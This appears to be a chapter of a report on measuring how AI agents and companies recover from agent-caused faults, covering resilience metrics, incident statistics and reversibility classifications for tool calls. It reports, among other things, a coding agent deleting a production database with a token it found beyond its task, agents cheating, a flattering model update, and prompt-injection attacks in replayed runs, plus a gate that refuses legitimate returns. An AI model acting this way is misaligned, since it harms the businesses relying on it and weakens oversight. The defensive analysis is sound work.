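Another measure is the smallest disturbance from which the system does not recover. The table lists this as 120 records for the shared database, although the true threshold is 100, because no test fell between the two. A figure measured this way is either exact or too high, so a company should add tests between the largest fault its system survived and the smallest it did not.

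Lundström also proposes an average rate of return, which counts a disturbance as zero if the system never recovers from it. The shared database scores 0.32 per hour and the separate databases 0.20 under his formula, with its usual adjustment of one time unit. The shared database scores higher even though it never recovers from one fault in five, so the average rate is a poor summary when some failures are permanent.

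These tests apply one disturbance at a time, but an agent can repeat a mistake within minutes. Suppose two faults each create 60 wrong records in the shared database. If they are 30 minutes apart, the second brings the total to about 96 and the system recovers, but if they are 20 minutes apart, the total passes 103 and it doesn't. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) studies how far apart large disturbances must be before analysts can treat them as independent. Beyond that spacing, the chance of surviving several disturbances is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A system that recovers from 99% of faults then has a 37% chance of recovering from 100 in a row.

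### The area of lost performance

Recovery time treats a complete outage and a slight slowdown as equal if they last equally long. In 2003 Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure of earthquake resilience that includes the depth of the loss as well as its duration. It starts from a curve Q(t), the percentage of normal performance that a system delivers at time t, and adds up the shortfall from the start of the disruption, t₀, to full recovery, t₁:

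lost performance = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Suppose an agent normally handles 30 support tickets an hour and has two four-hour outages. In the first, it stops completely, then restarts at full capacity. The area between normal and actual capacity is 100 × 4 = 400 percentage-point hours, or 120 tickets. In the second, it drops to half capacity and improves steadily back to normal. The area is a triangle of ½ × 50 × 4 = 100 percentage-point hours, or 30 tickets. If a complete outage costs $100 an hour, the outages cost $400 and $100. The expected-loss formula, with c fixed at $100 an hour, would put both at $400.

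To use this measure, a company has to define performance and record it regularly. If Q is the number of tickets closed, an agent that closes every ticket by issuing a wrong refund shows no loss. Counting only tickets closed correctly fixes that, but the area still doesn't reflect how bad each error is. If the agent answers one ticket by sending a confidential price list to the wrong client, that adds 3.3 percentage-point hours, less than 1% of the area of the complete outage, but it may cost the company far more than the outage.

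The area also doesn't show how the loss is spread over time. An hour with no service has the same area as 100 hours at 99% service. If performance settles permanently at 95%, the area grows by five percentage-point hours every hour, so the total depends on when the assessor stops counting.

### Recovery time and recovery point objectives

Disaster-recovery planners set targets in advance. The *recovery time objective* is the longest time a service may be unavailable. The *recovery point objective* limits how much recent data a company may lose, measured in time. A crash just before the nightly backup destroys nearly 24 hours of work, so nightly backups can meet a recovery point objective of 24 hours but not one of an hour. To check both targets after a drill, the company needs to know when the last usable copy was made, when the failure began and when service returned.

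The targets suit crashes, which people usually notice at once, but an agent's error can stay hidden while everything appears to work. Suppose a company backs up its customer database every hour, on the hour. At 9:30 on Monday morning an agent starts overwriting addresses with wrong ones, and someone notices at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. The last clean backup is from 9 a.m. on Monday, so restoring it discards 54 hours of everyone's work, even with hourly backups. If the restore takes an hour, the recovery time, counted from the first wrong address, is 54.5 hours.

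A log of individual changes would let the company reverse the agent's edits and keep all other changes. Copying data continuously to a second site doesn't help, since it copies the wrong addresses too.

Restoring an agent involves more than restoring its database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, counts memory, task lists, permissions, credentials, shared workspaces and the conditions that trigger an action as part of an agent's state. It also includes a link to the outside commitments that this state authorized. Restoring only part of the state can cause new failures. If the company restores Monday's task list, the agent may again pay invoices that it paid on Tuesday. Ding and colleagues found that the 435 works in the survey focus more on storing and retrieving state than on recovering it.

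### Recovery of what, for whom and to which baseline

Meyer organizes the ecological definitions of resilience around a question from Carpenter and colleagues, "resilience of what to what?" Answering it for an agent involves value judgements as well as technical choices, starting with which variable has to recover. *Using resilience to predict the effects of disturbance* describes simulated animal populations whose food supply dropped by 10%. Populations in systems with higher resilience scores suffered less from the shortage, but the scores did not predict how long the populations took to recover. Similarly, a high score for an agent system as a whole may be a poor predictor of how soon customers' addresses are corrected.

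Recovery time also depends on the acceptable level of error. In the shared database, recovery from ten wrong records takes 22 minutes if five are acceptable and 72 minutes if only one is. Five errors may be tolerable in newsletter preferences, but even one may be too many in patients' allergy records.

People can also disagree about whose losses count. To a manager who wants little damage to the trees, Ludwig and colleagues note, a budworm outbreak is a loss of resilience, but if the aim is to renew the forest, it is part of a stable cycle. When an agent's performance drops by one point, every customer could wait slightly longer, or one customer in a hundred could get no service. The area of lost performance is the same, so a company that cares about the difference has to measure recovery separately for each group of customers.

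The baseline is usually the state before the failure, but that state may be out of date or bad. The company with the wrong addresses could aim to restore Monday's database or the one it would have had on Wednesday if the agent had worked properly. *Quantifying resilience* argues against treating resilience as a virtue, since reefs overgrown with algae and city centres in poverty traps can also be highly resilient. A team of agents that has learned to cheat may be resilient in the same way, since some of Vaid's agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. If the baseline is how the team behaved last week, a quick return to cheating after each correction would count as good recovery.

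## What incident records say about recovery time

Incident records show how a system recovered from faults that happened in operation, while fault injection shows how it recovers from faults that a tester chose. Companies often summarize incident records as the mean time to recovery (MTTR), the total recovery time divided by the number of incidents. A single recovery is easy to check, as Candea and colleagues pointed out, but the average over a few dozen incidents often rises after a real improvement or falls without one.

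### Why the mean misleads

Most recoveries are short and a few are very long, so the mean depends mostly on the long ones. Suppose a company has ten incidents. Nine of them take 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 minutes to recover from, and the tenth takes 570. The mean is 80 minutes, and the tenth incident accounts for 71% of the total recovery time.

The company then buys a tool that shortens every recovery by 20%. In summer the nine shorter incidents happen again and now take between 8 and 48 minutes. The long one is worse than in spring and would have taken 900 minutes, but the tool cuts it to 720. MTTR is now 90 minutes, 13% higher than in spring, even though the tool shortened every recovery.

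Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report from Google, measured how often this happens with real data. He split a company's past incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, compared the two means, and repeated the process many times. Courtney Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022) gives the number of incidents for the three unnamed companies, and Benninghoff (2024), in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*, quotes the results:

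| Company | Incidents on record | Runs in which MTTR got worse | Runs in which MTTR improved by 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 350 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 2,186 | 20% | 64% |

Even at company C, which had the most data, MTTR appeared to get longer in one run out of five despite the simulated improvement. When Davidovič ran the simulation with no improvement, MTTR still appeared to get much shorter or much longer in many runs.

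Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. They came from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports on software failures that she started in 2021. In her conference talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) said that MTTR got longer about a third of the time, even though half of the incidents had become shorter. CSO, a security news site, reports that a 10% cut did not reliably lower MTTR, however many incidents the VOID researchers included.

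Extreme skew would explain why more data helps so little. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, a post on a software-reliability blog, simulates a service with 25 incidents a month and a true mean recovery time of 15 minutes. The durations follow a power law, in which about 62% of incidents last one minute and a very few last for hours or days. The monthly mean was below 5 minutes in the first two months, about 12 in the third, back below 5 by the eighth, and far higher in the twelfth. A manager would probably conclude that recovery had worsened, steadily improved and then worsened again, though the service had not changed. The post offers no evidence that real recovery times follow a power law. If very long recoveries are rarer than a power law predicts, a company with thousands of incidents can trust its mean more.

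Another post, Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), rejects MTTR on principle. Factory statisticians hold that an average can't characterize a process that is out of control, and a system is by definition out of control during an incident. This seems too strong, since it would also rule out averages over very large pools of incidents. Benninghoff concludes more narrowly that one organization has too few events, so the only realistic way to test a safeguard is to sample across many firms.

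The frequency of failures is no easier to track than recovery time. Benninghoff simulated a large firm that suffers about one data breach every three years and adopts a control that cuts the rate by 25%. In the five years after adopting the control, the firm had fewer breaches than in the previous five in 48% of runs and more in 29%. The periods before and after had to be 250 years each for about 96% of runs to show fewer breaches. An assessor who gives up on estimating failure probability from a company's own incident records will therefore have the same difficulty estimating recovery time from them.

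### What the records leave out

Recovery times are partly subjective because someone has to decide when each incident began and ended. Nash calls duration "grey data" for this reason. One quarter's figures for the video company Wistia included a 116-hour incident that turned out to be a log update and had caused little concern.

Incident records omit failures that nobody notices. According to CSO, the VOID researchers ask whether a month of failed backups counts as an incident if neither the team nor its customers notice. Such gaps can make better monitoring look like worse recovery. Suppose a company records 20 incidents with a mean recovery time of two hours, then installs a checker that finds five silent errors, each about 200 hours old. Its MTTR rises to nearly 42 hours because it now finds failures it used to miss.

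Duration is also a poor guide to harm. Nash found no correlation between duration and severity in the roughly 7,000 VOID incidents with data on both, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. The severity ratings are rough because most came from the companies' own status pages, but they don't support ranking incidents by duration.

### Alternatives to the mean

The median doesn't depend on how long the longest incidents last. In the spring and summer example, it falls from 22.5 to 18 minutes, which is the correct 20% drop. But that example is unusually tidy because the nine shorter incidents were the same in both seasons, and Nash warns that the median can also mislead.

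A small company can use its median recovery time to detect large improvements but not small ones. Suppose recovery times follow a typical skewed distribution, with a median of one hour and about two-thirds of recoveries taking between 13 minutes and 4.5 hours (a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale). A company has 25 incidents before a change and 25 after it. If the change shortens every recovery by 10%, the observed median will still get worse about 42% of the time, and the company would need about 1,700 incidents in each period to reduce that to 5%. If the change halves every recovery, the observed median will improve about 90% of the time.

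High percentiles show the long recoveries that a median hides, but they need even more data, since the 95th percentile of 25 incidents depends on the longest one or two. The share of incidents that meet a deadline is steadier. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company's internal handbook, keeps MTTR as a target but adds that staff should mitigate more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes. A 116-hour incident then counts as one miss, the same as a 31-minute incident. The share is still uncertain in small samples. If 20 of 25 incidents meet the deadline, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

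All of these measures go wrong if they cover only closed incidents. Suppose an agent causes ten faults in a month. Six recover after 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 9 hours, a mean of four hours. The other four are still open at the end of the month, 3, 12, 30 and 100 hours after they began. A report on closed incidents would show every fault recovering within nine hours. A survival curve uses the open ones too:

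S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every recovery time up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated share of faults still unrecovered after t hours, d is the number that recover at a given time, and n is the number known to be unrecovered just before that time.

| Hours since the fault | Open just before (n) | Recovered (d) | Still unrecovered, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
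| 4 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 35% |

The fault that had been open for three hours is counted in the first two rows but not in later ones, because nobody knows yet whether it will take more than four hours to recover. The median recovery time is six hours, and only about 65% of faults recover within nine hours.

The method assumes that open cases are open only because the observation period ended. If staff close a hopeless case to tidy the list, the curve will be too optimistic. A leaked price list should stay on the curve permanently as unrecovered, so that the curve levels off above zero. Software security has a similar measure. Pixee's *MTTR in Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the security company Veracode's "half-life" for software flaws, the time developers take to fix half of those discovered. It was 252 days in 2025 and 243 in 2026. The half-life omits undiscovered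 flaws, just as a survival curve for agents omits unnoticed faults.

Companies can also report detection and repair separately. GitLab, for example, aims to detect more than 80% of serious incidents internally. If detection time falls from five hours to two while repair time rises from one hour to four, total recovery time stays at six hours and doesn't reflect either change. Recovery-time metrics for agents also need to separate detection from repair, and detection needs its own deadlines.

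Nash mainly recommends studying individual incidents closely, including near misses, and recording how many people and teams each one involved. This is also more practical for AI agents, because few companies have published records of enough recoveries to calculate anything from them.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file.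 Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume in nine seconds |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms have customers at the counter and no record of their bookings |
| After about 30 hours | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup; Railway can't say whether it can recover the rest |
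| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) gives the date of the announcement. Recovery took about 30 hours if the rental firms could manage with records from January, and about three days if they needed their current bookings. Detection took less than ten minutes, so nearly all of the recovery time in either case was spent on repair.

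Repair depended on a copy that Crane didn't know about. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane believed they were gone. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The company also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up any backups.

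Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. If so, the remaining loss is the weekend's disruption, including the full day Crane spent helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

A longer undo window would have avoided most of this. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, but deletions through its API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window. With that window, Crane could probably have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon, since he noticed the loss within ten minutes.

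Public AI incident databases describe the PocketOS deletion at different stages. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. An early news report in the AI Incident Database, *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives an expected recovery time of weeks, though the database's own page on PocketOS mentions the later recovery. An analyst who relied on the early accounts would greatly overstate the residual loss.

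Customers reported smaller, less publicized cases on Railway's support forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to look into a connection error. The customer says the agent deleted the database and a disk with about 400 MB of backups, and that there was no other copy. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had to cite the PocketOS case when asking Railway to check its disaster backups for another company's lost data. If Railway runs that check only for customers who know to ask for it, recoverability depends partly on what the customer knows.

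Incident records also include false alarms. danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, reported a total loss after the agent said it had erased a volume. Railway replied that the changes had been discarded, so the deletion never took effect. A simple count of complaints would include this near miss as a lost database.

### A television season, a government portal and a model update

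In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The case shouldn't count as an agent failure unless better evidence appears.

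The reported deletion of a reality TV season is informative about recovery whether or not an AI agent caused it, since the lost edit is equally hard to replace either way. The backup had failed, and whoever is responsible for the server may not have known until they needed it. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again. Örn puts the lost work at many hundreds of days. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) gives the original premiere date as 22 November, and TV4 has moved it to 2027.

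Detection latency can differ between an AI developer and the organization its agent affects. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government's detection latency was about three months, regardless of when OpenAI found out. During that time, the government could not check for damage or warn anyone affected.

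A faulty model can cause harm without taking any action. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night they changed its system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

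OpenAI thus took about three days to detect the problem and about two to fix it. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because test scores and trials with users looked good. OpenAI had kept the old model and could restore it exactly, but it could not undo the decisions people had made on the new model's advice.

### How far the cases generalize

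The cases suggest that an agent can do damage in seconds, and that how long the repair takes depends largely on what people saved beforehand. Railway had an offsite copy and needed three days, while TV4 had only raw footage and needed months. OpenAI had the complete previous model and needed a day to restore it after deciding to do so.

Even with a good backup, getting permission to use it can take up much of the recovery time. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* (2025), a page kept by a British government data team, describes an ordinary data loss and doesn't mention AI. Staff identified the problem at 9:00, began restoring from a snapshot at 9:50 and had the service back at 11:35. In between, they submitted three change requests, including one to turn off the database's deletion protection. The service returned 20 minutes after the last request, so a faster backup system would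 have saved little time.

Like the user reports that Reward Hacking in the Wild collected, these cases overrepresent dramatic incidents, so they can't show how often agents cause damage or how long recovery typically takes. Suppose agents cause 1,000 data losses in a year, and companies repair 990 of them within an hour but need days for the other ten. If half of the long recoveries become public but only one in 200 of the short ones, the public record will contain about five of each. About half of the published losses will have taken days to repair, compared with 1% of all losses.

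A larger collection doesn't remove this bias. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in reporting alarming ones. Incident records can also understate recovery time, because companies have reasons to keep their worst failures quiet and because the errors that take longest to recover from include those nobody has found yet.

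## Judging whether an agent's action can be undone

Incident records describe recovery after a failure, but someone has to judge whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it, often without having seen it go wrong. Early researchers calculated reversibility from a complete model of the environment, or had a simulated agent learn it by trial and error. Newer methods for AI agents rely mostly on labels that people or AI models give each tool in advance.

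### Origins in planning and robotics

In automated planning, a state is a set of facts, and an action adds some facts and deletes others. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) defines an action as reversible if further actions can lead back to the original state, so the answer is yes or no. A stricter version requires a single sequence of actions that works whatever the original state was. Setting a customer's status to "closed" without checking the old status fails this test, because no single sequence restores both "active" and "suspended".

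In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots both to do a task and to reset the scene afterwards. The robot scores each action by the learned value of resetting after it, and abandons any action that scores too low. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, the score estimates the probability that the reset will succeed, which is close to recoverability. In a small grid world, raising the minimum score from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%.

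Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a test of whether the agent can return to its starting state scores breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. They instead scored an action by how many other states it puts out of reach, on average, compared with doing nothing. They also warned against using the starting state as the baseline when other people are acting too. In their simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with that baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.

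Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, defined an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability of returning to the earlier state that the agent could achieve through its later actions. They estimated it by training a classifier to tell which of two observations came first. If vases are always intact first and broken later, the change between them is probably irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the classifier considers only a fixed number of steps and can miss longer ways back. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for learning without resets.

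Learning the scores takes a lot of experience, including experience of failure. A company can't let an agent keep emailing price lists to the wrong clients until the agent learns that this can't be undone.

### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi assign each tool call to one of five classes before the agent makes it:

| Class | Criterion | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up a customer's address |
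| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing a price list to a client |

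R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration. If only an administrator can restore a deleted file, the agent lacks the necessary authority, so the deletion belongs in R3. A message that a client has received belongs in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. The suggested policy ranges from letting the agent act freely on R0 actions to never letting it act alone on R4 actions.

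The classes don't measure severity, so a thank-you note to a client is in R4 along with the price list. The classes also assume that the tool works as requested, so they don't cover bugs in the tool.

A tool call is classed by its worst effect, so its class can depend on the details of the request as well as the tool. Rules can lower the class for a narrow form of request that is known to be harmless. Starting with SELECT isn't enough to qualify a database command, because SELECT commands normally only read data but can call functions that change it.

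Unknown tools go into R4. This default protects a company from dangers nobody has thought about, but until someone classifies it, a new tool that only looks up the weather is treated the same as one that wipes a disk. A company can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state first. The software has to confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead, and if saving fails, the original class applies. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

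Many tools already come with hints from their developers, such as the "read-only" and "destructive" flags in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi converted these flags into classes for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the converted class differed from their own label. The flags can't express R2. For 20 tools, an agent that relied on the flags would have acted without asking for the approval that Waghmare and Sufi's labels required.

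### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of these, 62.1% are labeled R0, 21.5% are labeled R4, and the rest fall in between. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something are labeled R4. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so its match rate is lower than the whole registry's would be. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives a match rate of about 74%.

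Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes. In R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in R1 to R3. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, Sufi agreed on one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. Errors in R1 matter most because that class lets an agent change things without asking first. A company using the registry should probably test the R1 entries before relying on them.

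Some of the disagreement arises because it is unclear which effects of an action count. Moving a meeting may automatically email everyone invited. The scheme ignores such incidental notices, so a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. One label per tool can also be too coarse. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

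Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to see which actions a gate based on the classes would have held for approval. In 949 of the runs, the agent's data contained planted malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of these 949 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

| Gate | Attack actions held for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
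|---|---|---|
| Classes, with web reads as possible leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Ask before every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Classes, with web reads as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The class-based gate caught 11 more attacks than the simple rule of asking before every write because of how it handled web requests. Once an agent has read data, a request to an outside web address could leak that data, so the gate raises the request to R4 unless the address is on an approved list. Without this check on web requests, the classes caught no more attacks than the simple rule. The replay supports guarding web requests, but it doesn't show that five classes catch more attacks than two. The classes also didn't save people much work, since both approaches needed about 1.6 approvals per harmless run. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the attack when asked.

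### Undo after later changes

Restoring the old state can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a file, sometimes adding someone else's later edit, and then trying three ways to undo the agent's edit. One of these was a merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge |
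|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file tested. If a method leaves the file unchanged, the agent's mistake remains until a person corrects it.

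In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, the agent made a commit (a saved set of changes), and a colleague then made another. A standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In SQLite, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also erased the new row. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a perfect recovery, so recovery tests also need to check that later legitimate work survives.

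Undoing a single change is safer than restoring everything. In another SQLite test, the researchers saved the old value of a row before the agent changed it, and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the undo did nothing.

The longer an agent's mistake goes undetected, the more likely it is that undoing it will also erase later changes. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file at random times, once every four hours on average. The chance that nobody has edited it since the agent's mistake is e^(−t/4) after t hours, which is 78% after one hour, 29% after five and 0.2% after a day. After a day, the backup may still be intact, but restoring it will almost certainly erase somebody's work.

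### POLAR's search for an undo plan

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further than labels and requires a plan for undoing an action before the agent may take it. The system checks tool calls that would change something against a handwritten catalog of tools, which uses five types of relation. In the table, w is the catalog author's confidence in an entry, from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Example from the airline catalog | Score |
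|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse: another tool undoes the action | None | w |
| Bounded: the action is reversible while a condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation: another action offsets it at a cost | Changing flights, which may mean paying a fare difference | w × (1 − loss) |
| Consumption: the action uses something up for good | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
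| External effect: the action reaches someone outside | Sending a certificate by email | 0 |

POLAR goes through the proposed actions from last to first, looks up a way to undo each one, and checks any conditions against the current data. If it finds a complete undo sequence, it gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the experiments, POLAR refused any call that had no complete undo sequence or whose sequence scored below 0.80.

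Suppose an agent proposes to add a bag to a reservation and then move the customer to a later flight. The undo plan is to change the flight back and then remove the bag. Say the flight change has w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, and the bag change has w = 0.99 and meets its condition:

flight: 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855

bag: 0.99

plan: min(0.855, 0.99) = 0.855

The plan passes. If the catalog's author had set the loss at 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would reject the plan. If the agent also proposed to email the customer a certificate, the score would be 0, and POLAR would report the email as the reason.

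This explanation is the main advantage over a bare label, because a person can check the plan and dispute it. But POLAR never runs the plan, so a missing or mistaken catalog entry can let a harmful action through. The Git tests show that even a documented undo command can fail.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. On the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24 for one of the stronger ones. In the shop tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it classified as external effects but which customers may legitimately want.

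Reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, not how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refusals as right or wrong. The gains may not come from the search for an undo plan. One variant of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline catalog has none, so this variant refused nearly every change, yet reward still rose by 0.087 for the model tested, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing almost everything can help a weak agent that often makes wrong changes, but it does more harm as agents get better.

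### The reversibility ratio of a task

*Revisable by Design* rates whole tasks instead of single actions. It sorts tools into four classes: those that change nothing, and those whose effects are reversible, compensable or irreversible. The *reversibility ratio* ρ is the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing or have reversible effects. If an agent has four tools for searching, two for editing drafts, one for sending invitations and one for paying a deposit, ρ is 6/8, or 0.75.

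The ratio is meant to predict how well an agent can adapt when a user changes a request partway through. In one test, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The agent went back to the first action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for it and continued from there. An AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5:

| Reversibility ratio | Agent that adapts partway | Agent told of the change at the start | Gap |
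|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 0.44 |

Adapting was much easier when every tool was harmless or reversible. Below 100%, the proportion of such tools (ρ) predicted little, and the gap even narrowed as ρ fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The paper's text reports a gap of 0.87 at the lowest ρ, but the scores in its table don't support that figure.

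The prediction may be weak partly because ρ counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. The paper infers that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that are costly or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least as often as its other tools. With ρ = 0.75, the formula gives at least 25 such actions in 100 steps, but an agent that mostly searches might take only one, such as sending an invitation. The ratio is still useful when a company decides which tools to give an agent, because it can be calculated before the agent acts.

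*Revisable by Design* also classes a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. Each classification fits some emails, because a correction largely repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing about a leaked price list. Before comparing ratios or class counts, a company therefore has to check how messages were classified in each.

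### A share of calls is not a share of risk

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 0.8% of sampled tool calls looked irreversible, while 21.5% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in R4. These figures are compatible because Anthropic's estimate measures actual use, and agents may rarely use the R4 tools. The two counts also use different definitions of irreversibility.

The estimate covers calls to one provider's models, and nearly half of them were for software engineering, where people can easily test and review the results. Claude labelled the calls, judging each on its own, and because so few were labelled irreversible, small labelling errors could change the estimate a lot. If Claude wrongly labelled one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points would be false alarms. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other errors,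 the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the calls may have had no effect on anyone.

Even an exact figure would not show how much of the risk comes from irreversible calls. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 800 are irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. Fixing a reversible mistake costs $10 on average, and an irreversible one costs $4,500:

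reversible calls: 99,200 × 0.01 × $10 = $9,920

irreversible calls: 800 × 0.01 × $4,500 = $36,000

The irreversible 0.8% of calls then cause 78% of the expected loss. If an irreversible mistake costs only $50, these calls cause about 4%. If error rates are equal, they cause more than half of the expected loss when an irreversible mistake costs more than 124 times as much as a reversible one. Error rates may differ, for instance because the agent or its users take more care with emails than with drafts.

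Even if few of an agent's calls are irreversible, they can affect a large share of tasks. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and spread evenly, and each task took 50 calls, the chance that a task included at least one would be 1 − 0.992^50, or 33%. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, so a company should count how many its own agent makes.

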